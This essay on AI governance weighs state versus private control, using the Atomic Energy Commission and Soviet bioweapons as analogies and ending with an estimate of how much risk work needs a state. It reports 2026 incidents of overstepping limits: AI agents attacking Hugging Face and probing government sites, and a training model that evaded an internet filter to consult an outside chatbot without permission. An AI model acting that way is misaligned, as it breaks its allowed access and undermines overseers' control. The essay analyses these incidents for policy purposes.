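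The AEC's own staff was more optimistic than the outside experts because the company had promised further tests. On August 2 the commissioners approved construction three to one, with Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before being satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The governor of Michigan asked for the experts' report, but the AEC refused to give it to him.

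The commissioners were not simply careless, since the company still needed a second license before it could run the reactor, and the AEC never claimed that accidents were impossible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* says the AEC aimed to protect the public without imposing excessive rules that would hold back the industry, which was hard when nobody had much experience with reactors. But as Walker and Wellock explain, safety was largely a matter of judgment, and officials were more confident that science would answer the open questions than that companies would build reactors. The conflict between the AEC's roles mattered most when the evidence was unclear, and much of the evidence about AI is still unclear.

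The Detroit reactor started up in 1963. Three years later a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted, though hardly any radiation escaped and nobody was hurt. By then Congress had made the AEC publish its outside experts' reports and hold public hearings. Congressional staff had also considered giving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it, mainly because they thought an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people.

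The AEC kept both roles for another 17 years. In 1972 it held hearings on emergency cooling systems, which pump water into a reactor that has lost its normal supply. Daniel Ford, a critic of the AEC, testified that a surprising number of people at the government's laboratories disagreed with its official position (*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, 2019). On October 11, 1974, President Gerald Ford signed a law that split the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate energy research agency, and both began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

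No accident at a commercial reactor is known to have killed a member of the public while the AEC was in charge. But because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, it kept experts' doubts from the public, favored building in close decisions, and eventually lost much of its credibility. Accidents still happened after the two roles were split between agencies. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator.

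### A state that created the danger

In the Soviet Union's biological weapons program, the state owned the laboratories, employed the scientists and kept the weapons, so there was no private industry to regulate. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or storing such weapons. The treaty came into force in 1975 but had no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet government secretly expanded its program through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially worked on vaccines and medicines. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

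Some scientists at Biopreparat, a Soviet agency that secretly developed biological weapons, worked on making the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the agency who later moved to the United States, said that the Soviet military kept tons of smallpox virus. The Soviet Union had supported the campaign to eradicate smallpox, and the campaign's success made the virus more useful as a weapon because people were no longer vaccinated against it.

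In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples. Scientists abroad argued for years about whether the official story was true. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

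The Soviet government understood the danger of germ weapons well enough to sign a treaty against them, and it fully controlled its own program. But Soviet leaders apparently doubted that the United States had given up its program, so they may have thought that obeying the treaty would leave them behind.

Democracies may behave differently from secretive dictatorships, but the American government also exposed its own citizens to fallout from nuclear tests. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for those weapons, also set radiation limits for private companies. If a democracy developed dangerous AI in secret, its courts, journalists and legislators would have little chance to notice a mistake.

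### Control without ownership

The Soviet Union owned its laboratories, but a government can control AI without owning the laboratories that develop it. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expect the United States to increase its control over AI companies step by step, using new powers as worries about national security grow. They think full nationalization is unlikely because the industry has more than a trillion dollars of private funding and because companies such as Google and Microsoft have built their AI laboratories into the rest of their business.

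They describe thirteen sets of measures, each ranging from ordinary regulation to nearly full control. Some management measures place officials inside a company to watch or direct its daily work. Others limit what a company may develop, which customers it may serve, or how it uses its computing power. Security measures include rules about which researchers may work for foreign rivals and which results a company must keep secret. Financial measures include special taxes and government shareholdings, so "soft" nationalization can involve some ownership.

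These measures could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. An official with power over a company's computers could reserve them for safety research or for speeding up a weapons program. Cheng and Katzke expect the American government not to slow AI down unless rivals such as China agree to do the same, so on their account the state could gain a great deal of control without slowing development. When the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, it interrupted their use but did not stop anyone from training the next ones.

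A reader of the essay objected that the legal and economic obstacles to full nationalization would matter little if the government became truly alarmed about superintelligence. Cheng replied that a government can get the control it wants over security matters without the trouble of ownership. He also expected officials to take several years to become as worried as AI safety researchers are, and to try milder measures in the meantime. Both could be right, since Cheng was describing the years before the government reached the level of alarm the reader had in mind. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly suggests that full state control in either country depends on how dangerous its government thinks AI has become.

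### The case for fewer developers

Seth Herd, in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, thinks government control could be the best available way to limit the number of groups that build AGI. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. With two developers, it is about 10%.

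But Herd also fears a more hostile race. If that race raised each project's chance of catastrophe from 5% to 25%, two projects would carry a total risk of about 44%, slightly more than the original ten. In this example, going from ten developers to two lowers the total risk only if each remaining project's chance of catastrophe stays below about 23%.

Herd replies that the race is not inevitable, because the United States and China could agree to keep AGI from everyone else, as the nuclear powers did with their weapons, and promise to share the wealth it creates. He also thinks governments are usually more patient than companies. The AEC was a counterexample, at least when officials believed they were in a race.

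It is easier to argue that states improve security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to protect their models from the most capable foreign spies without government help. The state can also order every developer in the country to stop. But a government could use both advantages without running the only AGI project, by sharing intelligence with several private laboratories and keeping the power to shut them down.

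Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralizing AGI development would be wise and asks how to make it safer if it happens. The paper proposes seven features:

- Staff would have to report dangerous capabilities quickly, and those who disagreed with their managers could have a representative argue their case anonymously.
- Both engineers and leaders could order an emergency pause, and the project would need to show that it was safe before it moved to each new stage.
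- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could forbid the project to train a new model or to give a model more freedom.
- Internal auditors would check how managers handled risk, while a separate team estimated the chance of catastrophe.
- One office would follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises, such as the theft of a model or a threat of military attack.
- Researchers would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI.
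- The board would set limits on how far AI systems could speed up the project's own research.

The paper's model for urgent warnings is a system that the American government set up in 1959 to carry critical intelligence to the president. Within a year, the system had cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

The board would have the power to stop the project, whereas the AEC's outside experts could only advise in 1956. But a president who wanted to win a race would have reason to appoint members who shared that aim. Congress would also have to create the board before the project became too urgent to constrain, and a government that centralizes AI in a hurry is unlikely to begin by giving experts that power.

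### Objections to a state-run project

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider an American project to build advanced AI and dominate its development worldwide. (This is Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett who expected society to respond to AI risk.) Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They think the project could fail in seven ways:

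- China could overtake the United States.
- Terrorists or hostile states could get hold of dangerous AI.
- Rivals could sabotage the project or start a war to stop it.
- Progress could stall for lack of chips or better methods.
- The AI could escape human control, perhaps because the project was in a rush.
- Even superintelligence might not give the United States a decisive advantage, for example if other countries could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
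- Officials could use the AI to seize power, or be unable to use it because people feared that they would.

They rate this project against light regulation, mutual threats of sabotage, and the option they prefer, an "off switch" that would let governments halt dangerous AI worldwide. The ratings are their own judgments.

| Course of events | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
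|---|---|---|---|---|
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off switch and global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

On these ratings, moving from light regulation to a national project would make misuse less likely, but it would make war and lasting tyranny more likely and leave the danger of losing control as high as before. Barnett and Scher do think a national project could make a halt easier. If it brought all American developers together, the government would have fewer developers to stop, and if its leaders recognized the danger, they could turn to building the technology for a halt. Barnett and Scher don't oppose state power in general, because a worldwide halt would need a lot of it.

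Adam Thierer objects to state control for almost the opposite reason. He wrote *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) amid talk of government stakes in AI companies. He argues that every form of nationalization rests on the idea that AI is too important to leave to competition, an idea he rejects. Officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and he expects this to damage innovation, free speech and the country's competitiveness. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

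Some people want the government to own AI companies in order to share their profits, but a tax can do that without giving officials a say in what the companies build. A tax would not prevent someone from stealing a model or the model from escaping. General rules might help with those risks, depending on what they require.

The legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock answer supporters of free markets in AI more directly. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), they point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons without government interference. If AI becomes comparably powerful, they think a completely hands-off policy will be just as hard to defend. This argument doesn't apply if AI stays much less dangerous than nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do.

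Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and has written about AI risk, worries that governments will act too early, because they find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to control home taping. Personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. Karnofsky also fears that governments pay more attention to beating other countries than to dangers that threaten everyone.

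The effects of delay can be just as hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a powerful model once people have copied it. So Karnofsky's worry is a better argument against detailed early rules than against early preparation, and he wants governments to hire experts, pay for safety research and keep their options open.

Many people also fear that control of AI would concentrate too much power in the government. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects American security agencies to take control through a series of small steps, each a reasonable response to a real threat. An agency that sees a model before release can delay it by asking for another week of tests. Once the agency classifies its findings, outsiders can no longer judge whether it was right. Leicht thinks such control could last, because the government could use the best AI to watch anyone else trying to build it. He also expects safety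 to suffer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the independent groups METR and Redwood Research investigated, and he would have trusted an investigation by an overconfident intelligence agency less.

Supporters of state control can reply that controlling such systems would also give private companies dangerous power, and that voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. Leicht accepts that the security threats are real and doesn't expect anyone to stop the government from responding. He wants to divide the power by keeping civilian agencies involved, passing a law soon, and giving outside evaluators a formal role. He warns that Congress often hands the president more power when it acts in a crisis, as it did with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks.

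### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose what they call *radical optionality*, in which governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but acquire the information, expertise and legal authority to regulate it well if they need to. The proposal is radical because it would let governments spend almost any amount of money on preparation.

Winter and Bullock want developers to report the results of safety tests and their security measures to a government office, and to publish whatever is safe to disclose. Auditors would check the reports, and the law would protect employees who revealed serious dangers even if nobody had broken a law. Governments would also test models, set security standards and hire more experts than they currently need. They think the burden on companies would be small. Under the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, about five companies would each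 have sent the government an email every few months.

Regulators could also update technical definitions without waiting for a new law. The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1, which was among the best of its day. Lawmakers would have needed a new bill to change the limit.

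The proposal rests on four assumptions:

- AI could transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and could do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- Its military uses will eventually require some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the ability to oversee it.

Because of the first and last of these, the plan can work only if AI doesn't advance too quickly. Suppose a government starts in 2026 and needs four years to hire staff, build secure laboratories and learn to use its new powers. It would be ready in 2030, well before AI that arrives in 2036, but it would be only halfway through its preparations if superintelligence arrived in 2028, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation would no longer be enough if such AI were about to arrive and serious dangers had appeared.

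A prepared government must also decide when to act. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, and officials took a year to agree that the danger was real and put a rule into effect, AI would be handling tasks eight times as long by then. Winter and Bullock note that institutions often misjudge exponential growth until it is too late. That is a good reason to prepare early, but also a reason to doubt that officials will recognize when to act. Governments could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which test results would trigger a rule.

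Critics fear that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them, or that a government will turn those powers against its opponents. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise the regulators, and that most of the measures they propose collect information without giving anyone power to punish. They left wider emergency powers out of their proposals partly because of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. But preparation can still do harm beyond the money it costs, because a testing laboratory could help a government find AI that is useful for attacking others.

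They defend almost unlimited spending by arguing that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. That argument works if failure would only waste money. But a program with a 5% chance of preventing a disaster and an equal chance of causing one just as bad would do no good on average, however cheap it was.

### When state involvement has reduced risk

States have reduced risk most reliably when the people who judged safety did not also have to make the technology succeed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could refuse a license without failing at its main job, unlike its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also had to promote nuclear power. A separate regulator is not always essential, since American flying became far safer in the decades before 1996, when the federal aviation agency also had a duty to promote it. But because crashes drive customers away, safety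 and promotion conflict less in aviation than they would for a secret AI project. The American center that tests AI models may face some of the AEC's conflict, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business.

A regulator also needs information that the people it oversees would prefer to withhold. The Atomic Energy Commission had its experts' warning in 1956 but overrode it, and Congress then made such warnings public so that others could object. Evidence of what happened in Sverdlovsk survived partly because two doctors disobeyed the authorities. Leicht's model for AI is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and can demand evidence but cannot write the rules. An investigator that doesn't write the rules has less reason to protect a regulator from embarrassment.

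Outside inspection matters most when the state itself runs the dangerous program. The Soviet Union cheated on a germ weapons treaty that had no inspectors. The Soviet Union and the United States destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty that let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections don't fully explain the difference, because missiles are also easier to count than microbes. Large data centers are fairly easy to count too, but a copied AI model would be almost as easy to hide as a vial of anthrax.

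Rivals accept inspections and limits when each gains from the other's restraint. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons suited both superpowers, which kept building their own. The United States and China likewise share an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to design a virus, and in preventing either country from losing control of a powerful system. But their interests conflict over which of them leads, so an agreement requiring either one to give up its lead would be much harder to reach.

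## How much of the work needs a state?

No company can sign a treaty, so an agreement between the United States and China needs both governments. The rest of AI risk governance is less clear-cut, because companies already test their own models, guard them and sometimes stop training them. The work divides roughly into five tasks:

- testing models for dangerous abilities and behavior
- securing them, so that thieves can't get in and the models can't get out
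- holding back when competition rewards speed
- responding to incidents
- agreeing on limits across borders

The state-dependent share includes only work that would stop if governments did nothing about AI, so it excludes the care a company takes because victims could sue it under existing law.

### Testing models

Developers already do a lot of testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's life: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' written policies share many features, including conditions for halting development.

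It is less certain that a company will act on a bad result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision, which needs no approval from outside the company.

Outside auditors can help, but without a law they see only what the company lets them see. In September 2026 Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the same sort of access that OpenAI's employees have. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* examines the agreements OpenAI signed with four organizations on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just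 because a finding is unfavorable. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), although it had proposed a broader survey.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and they cannot read its staff's internal messages. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the terms a retreat.

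A state could require access, protect an auditor's right to publish, and keep a dangerous model off the market. Amodei proposed roughly this division of work in June. He would let either a government agency or authorized private firms test models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), but only the government could block a release.

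Some private testing also happens because of the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the European Union, and says some of its internal practices go further than either requires. That is a good sign if the extra practices would survive without the laws. But Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and keeps a separate policy of its own. He worries that any company could satisfy a legal requirement with a document that has little effect on what the company does.

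### Insurers and standards bodies

Insurers could encourage safety by charging careful developers less, or by refusing to cover a developer that won't allow an inspection. But to do this, they need to estimate their losses. In the 1980s, American courts made lawsuits over dangerous products so unpredictable that makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to afford insurance, and some could not get it. The risk of an AI catastrophe would be even harder to price, because there are no past cases to learn from.

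Standards bodies can write rules before legislators understand a subject. In the 1960s, the American Law Institute, a private organization of legal experts, wrote a rule that manufacturers could be liable for dangerous products no matter how careful they had been. Most US states adopted the rule within a few years, but it took public courts to make it binding on companies that disliked it.

### Dean Ball's private regulators

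Both examples come from Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes a way to let private bodies do most of the regulating. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses several private regulators that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these regulators. The regulator publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
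3. A developer that meets the standards gets a certificate. People harmed by someone who misused its models can then no longer sue it in *tort*, the branch of law that lets victims claim compensation for wrongful harm.
4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its regulator withdraws the certificate.
5. The commission audits the regulators too. If it revokes a regulator's license, every developer that the regulator certified loses its protection.

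The last rule is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient regulator. If a careless company causes a disaster, a careful company under the same lax regulator could lose its own protection, so the careful company has a reason to choose a different regulator.

Ball prefers private regulators to a single agency because they could compete, specialize and try new methods, including using AI to monitor AI. He accepts that many people qualified to work for them would come from the AI industry and might own shares in AI companies. A law could require these people to sell their shares, or limit how many of these people a regulator may employ.

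Ball wants to protect developers from lawsuits over misuse because he thinks AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the phone company. He also notes that courts usually ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable. Since people use intelligence for everything, a developer of general intelligence could foresee almost any harm, and judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would decide which harms the developer had to pay for.

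The comparison with telephones has limits, because an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help a fraudster, which a phone company can't do with its network. Amodei opposes the kind of exchange Ball proposes. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei writes that obeying AI rules should not protect a company from liability, and that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He also thinks liability alone would not be enough.

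Private bodies would do nearly all the daily work in Ball's scheme, but it still depends on a legal bargain that would not exist without the state. A legislature has to pass it, and developers will want the certificate only if they are afraid of being sued. Suppose certification costs a developer $50 million a year. The developer will join if it expects lawsuits over misuse to cost $200 million a year, but not if courts rarely blame developers for what their users do and the expected cost is $10 million.

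Ball's scheme also doesn't protect a developer from liability if its own model escapes during a test and harms strangers. This is sensible, but it means the certificate offers no extra legal reward for preventing the sort of incident that became prominent in 2026.

### Securing models

A company has good reasons to protect a model that was expensive to train. It has less reason to consider the harm a thief might do to others, so it may spend too little on security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses a RAND scale of five security levels. When the paper appeared in draft in September 2024, no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably stop organized cybercriminals and dishonest employees. The fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states, and companies may need help from intelligence agencies to reach it.

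Private organizations can do much of the work of containing a model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had its own AI agents look for ways out of its training systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that allowed limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. METR and Redwood Research then found several more, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet.

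OpenAI invited these searches. A rival that didn't want to know its weaknesses could decline to look for them, and only a government could require it to. Governments also know things about foreign spies that they don't share widely. Even so, a developer can fix most ordinary security problems with money and skilled staff, and the largest developers have plenty of both.

### Holding back under competition

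In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources toward safety. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that it paused in September for the second time in three months. That pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI has also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards.

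Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment (how well it follows its developers' intentions) and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

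The companies presented all of these decisions as their own, unlike the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, which the Commerce Department imposed. The decisions are therefore evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible.

But the pauses were short, and they covered only part of the business. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it had planned to start training their successor. The state may also have contributed indirectly to OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and probed government websites, so OpenAI had reason to fear what officials would do if it carried on as before.

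In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules that the company writes for itself. According to Semafor's report at the time, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

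One reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the old promise would have mattered most in a close race, which is when the new policy relaxes it. Anthropic's delay in November doesn't settle whether it would hold back in such a race. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race. The delay therefore shortened its lead but probably didn't end it.

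Amodei himself doesn't think that voluntary restraint is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, he describes how companies can push one another toward safety. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". But he also wants laws, because one company that goes back on its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public in danger, as InfoCom reports. He proposes that legislation include five elements:

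- Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- A government agency or a licensed private body would test models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a better one.
- Companies could not train or deploy more capable models unless their safeguards had kept pace.

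The waiting period is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster. Anthropic plans to try a waiting period voluntarily, but for only 14 days, according to Reuters, as cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

The difference roughly measures how much restraint depends on a law. A voluntary wait of 14 days is 77% too short if the right wait is 60 days, and 84% too short if it is 90. This is one measure from one company, and Anthropic may lengthen its wait after the trial. Amodei might also be asking for more than he needs because he expects Congress to bargain. But companies rarely state both what they will do alone and what they think everyone should have to do.

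OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards that would limit how far AI can exceed human abilities, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. They say these standards would let developers take precautions without falling behind, and that OpenAI's own pause set it back against competitors. OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

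Measuring AI's abilities for such a standard would be difficult. OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from letting a model reason in steps. OpenAI calculated its published scores with its own software, so outsiders can't check them, and a limit that competitors can't verify would do little to reassure them.

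The companies would also have trouble agreeing on a pause by themselves. Ball warns that even sharing safety information could break antitrust law, and an agreement to slow down would probably carry a greater legal risk. A government could permit such an agreement and impose it on companies that refused to join.

A company that wants a law for selfish reasons can still be right that it won't hold back enough without one. Some people suspect the companies' motives, and Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Others think Amodei asks for too little, since he still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that people cannot control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

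### Responding to incidents

Private organizations did most of the work of finding and stopping the AI agent incidents that became public in 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents, and independent evaluators investigated. Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which its models had acted against outside systems. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News.

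The incident of September 20 went better in some ways. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) describes a model in training that was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It got around a filter on internet addresses and, without permission, asked an outside chatbot for help. The chatbot did not identify the person. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen, and stopping the run took about two and a half hours.

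No government agency could easily have reacted faster, because the model was running on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI had the monitoring data. In an emergency, the people closest to the system will nearly always have to act first, so the immediate response is one of the parts of the work that depend least on a state.

Disclosure is harder to leave to companies. Hugging Face had its own reasons to report an attack it had suffered, but a developer may prefer to keep quiet if its model misbehaves and no one outside notices. California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January, so some of the year's disclosures may not have been voluntary. The public record also leaves out incidents that nobody disclosed, so companies may look better at disclosure than they are.

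A state can investigate without the company's consent and warn other possible victims. If a model escapes onto computers in several countries, police may also need to seize machines whose owners have done nothing wrong. Companies can't seize those machines, although cloud providers can shut down accounts on their own systems.

### Agreeing on limits across borders

Ball thinks private regulators could work across borders more easily than governments can. Laboratories in Paris and Seoul could follow the same private standard without waiting for a treaty, and scientists from rival countries can compare safety methods. But no private body can let inspectors into an American military data center or promise that China's army will stop training a model.

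A limit on AI training would need ways to check that everyone complied. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes sending mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen AI chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The test shows whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. The paper also proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if they regulate frontier AI properly.

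Private companies would have to build much of this technology. They also control the supply, since many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for the nuclear goods that countries control. Even without any government's help, those suppliers could in theory refuse to sell to reckless customers. But they would give up sales that a competitor might take, and they couldn't inspect a customer who lied.

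### An illustrative estimate

The figures below are judgments invented for illustration. They roughly fit the evidence, but other people could reasonably choose different ones. A task's weight is its share of the whole job of governing AI risk. Its state-dependence is the fraction of the task that would go undone without the state. Multiplying the two for each task and adding the results gives the share of the whole job that depends on the state.

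| Task | Weight | State-dependence | Weight × state-dependence | What mainly needs a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | Compulsory access, power to block a release |
| Securing them | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.120 | Defense against foreign spies |
| Holding back under competition | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 | Rules that bind every competitor |
| Responding to incidents | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.060 | Compulsory disclosure and investigation |
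| Agreeing on limits across borders | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.150 | Treaties and inspections |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.605 | |

On these figures, about 60% of the work depends on states. Companies, auditors and others could do the remaining 40% without them.

Now suppose that AI becomes much more important. A delay that loses six weeks of revenue costs a company about $6 billion if it earns $50 billion a year from its models, and about $58 billion if it earns $500 billion. Some of the harm the delay prevents would have fallen on other people, so the company weighs only part of that benefit against its loss. It also has more reason to limit what auditors see and to release a model despite a worrying test. To reflect this, we can raise the state-dependence of holding back from 0.8 to 0.95 and that of testing from 0.3 to 0.4. The share of the work that needs a state then rises from 0.605 to 0.6675.

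How much work gets done depends on whether the state does its part. Let *s* be the state-dependent share and *p* the probability that the state does all of it. If everyone else does their part in full, the expected fraction of the work that gets done is:

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *p*

If the state has a 0.25 probability of doing its part, the expected share of the work that gets done is 0.395 + 0.605 × 0.25 = 0.546 before the stakes rise and 0.3325 + 0.6675 × 0.25 = 0.499 afterward. Less gets done even though AI matters more, because more of the work now depends on a state that is no more likely to do it. The probability would have to rise to about 0.32 to restore the original share.

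### Changing the assumptions

The share could also fall as the stakes grow. If AI can do more damage, victims can claim more in court, and a careless developer has more to lose. Customers, investors and job candidates may also reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay, by about 9% according to CNBC, as relayed by Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. (Other reports that day gave smaller gains, and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so this is slight evidence that investors like restraint.)

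Suppose these pressures lower the state-dependence of testing to 0.2 and of holding back to 0.6. The share of the work that needs a state then falls to 0.53, and with the same 0.25 chance of state action, the expected amount of work done rises to about 0.60. Such a drop in state-dependence is more plausible for moderate harms than for the largest ones, which no company could pay for. As a company grows richer, though, lawsuits can deter it from causing larger harms than before.

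The result also depends on which dangers a person worries about. Someone mainly worried about criminals might give the five tasks, in the table's order, weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05. Someone mainly worried that a race between countries will end in loss of control might choose 0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25.

| Assumptions | State-dependent share | Expected work done if *p* = 0.25 |
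|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.605 | 0.546 |
| Higher stakes make restraint costlier | 0.668 | 0.499 |
| Higher stakes make lawsuits and reputation more effective | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Misuse by criminals is the main worry | 0.495 | 0.629 |
| A race that ends in loss of control is the main worry | 0.705 | 0.471 |

The state-dependent share is between about half and 70% in all five rows. The range is narrow partly because four of the rows change only a few figures at a time or keep the original state-dependence, so it is not a margin of error.

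All the rows also assume that companies and auditors do everything they could do without the state. If they did only 80% of it, the original estimate of 0.546 would fall to 0.467. OpenAI's limited agreements with its evaluators suggest that 100% is too high.

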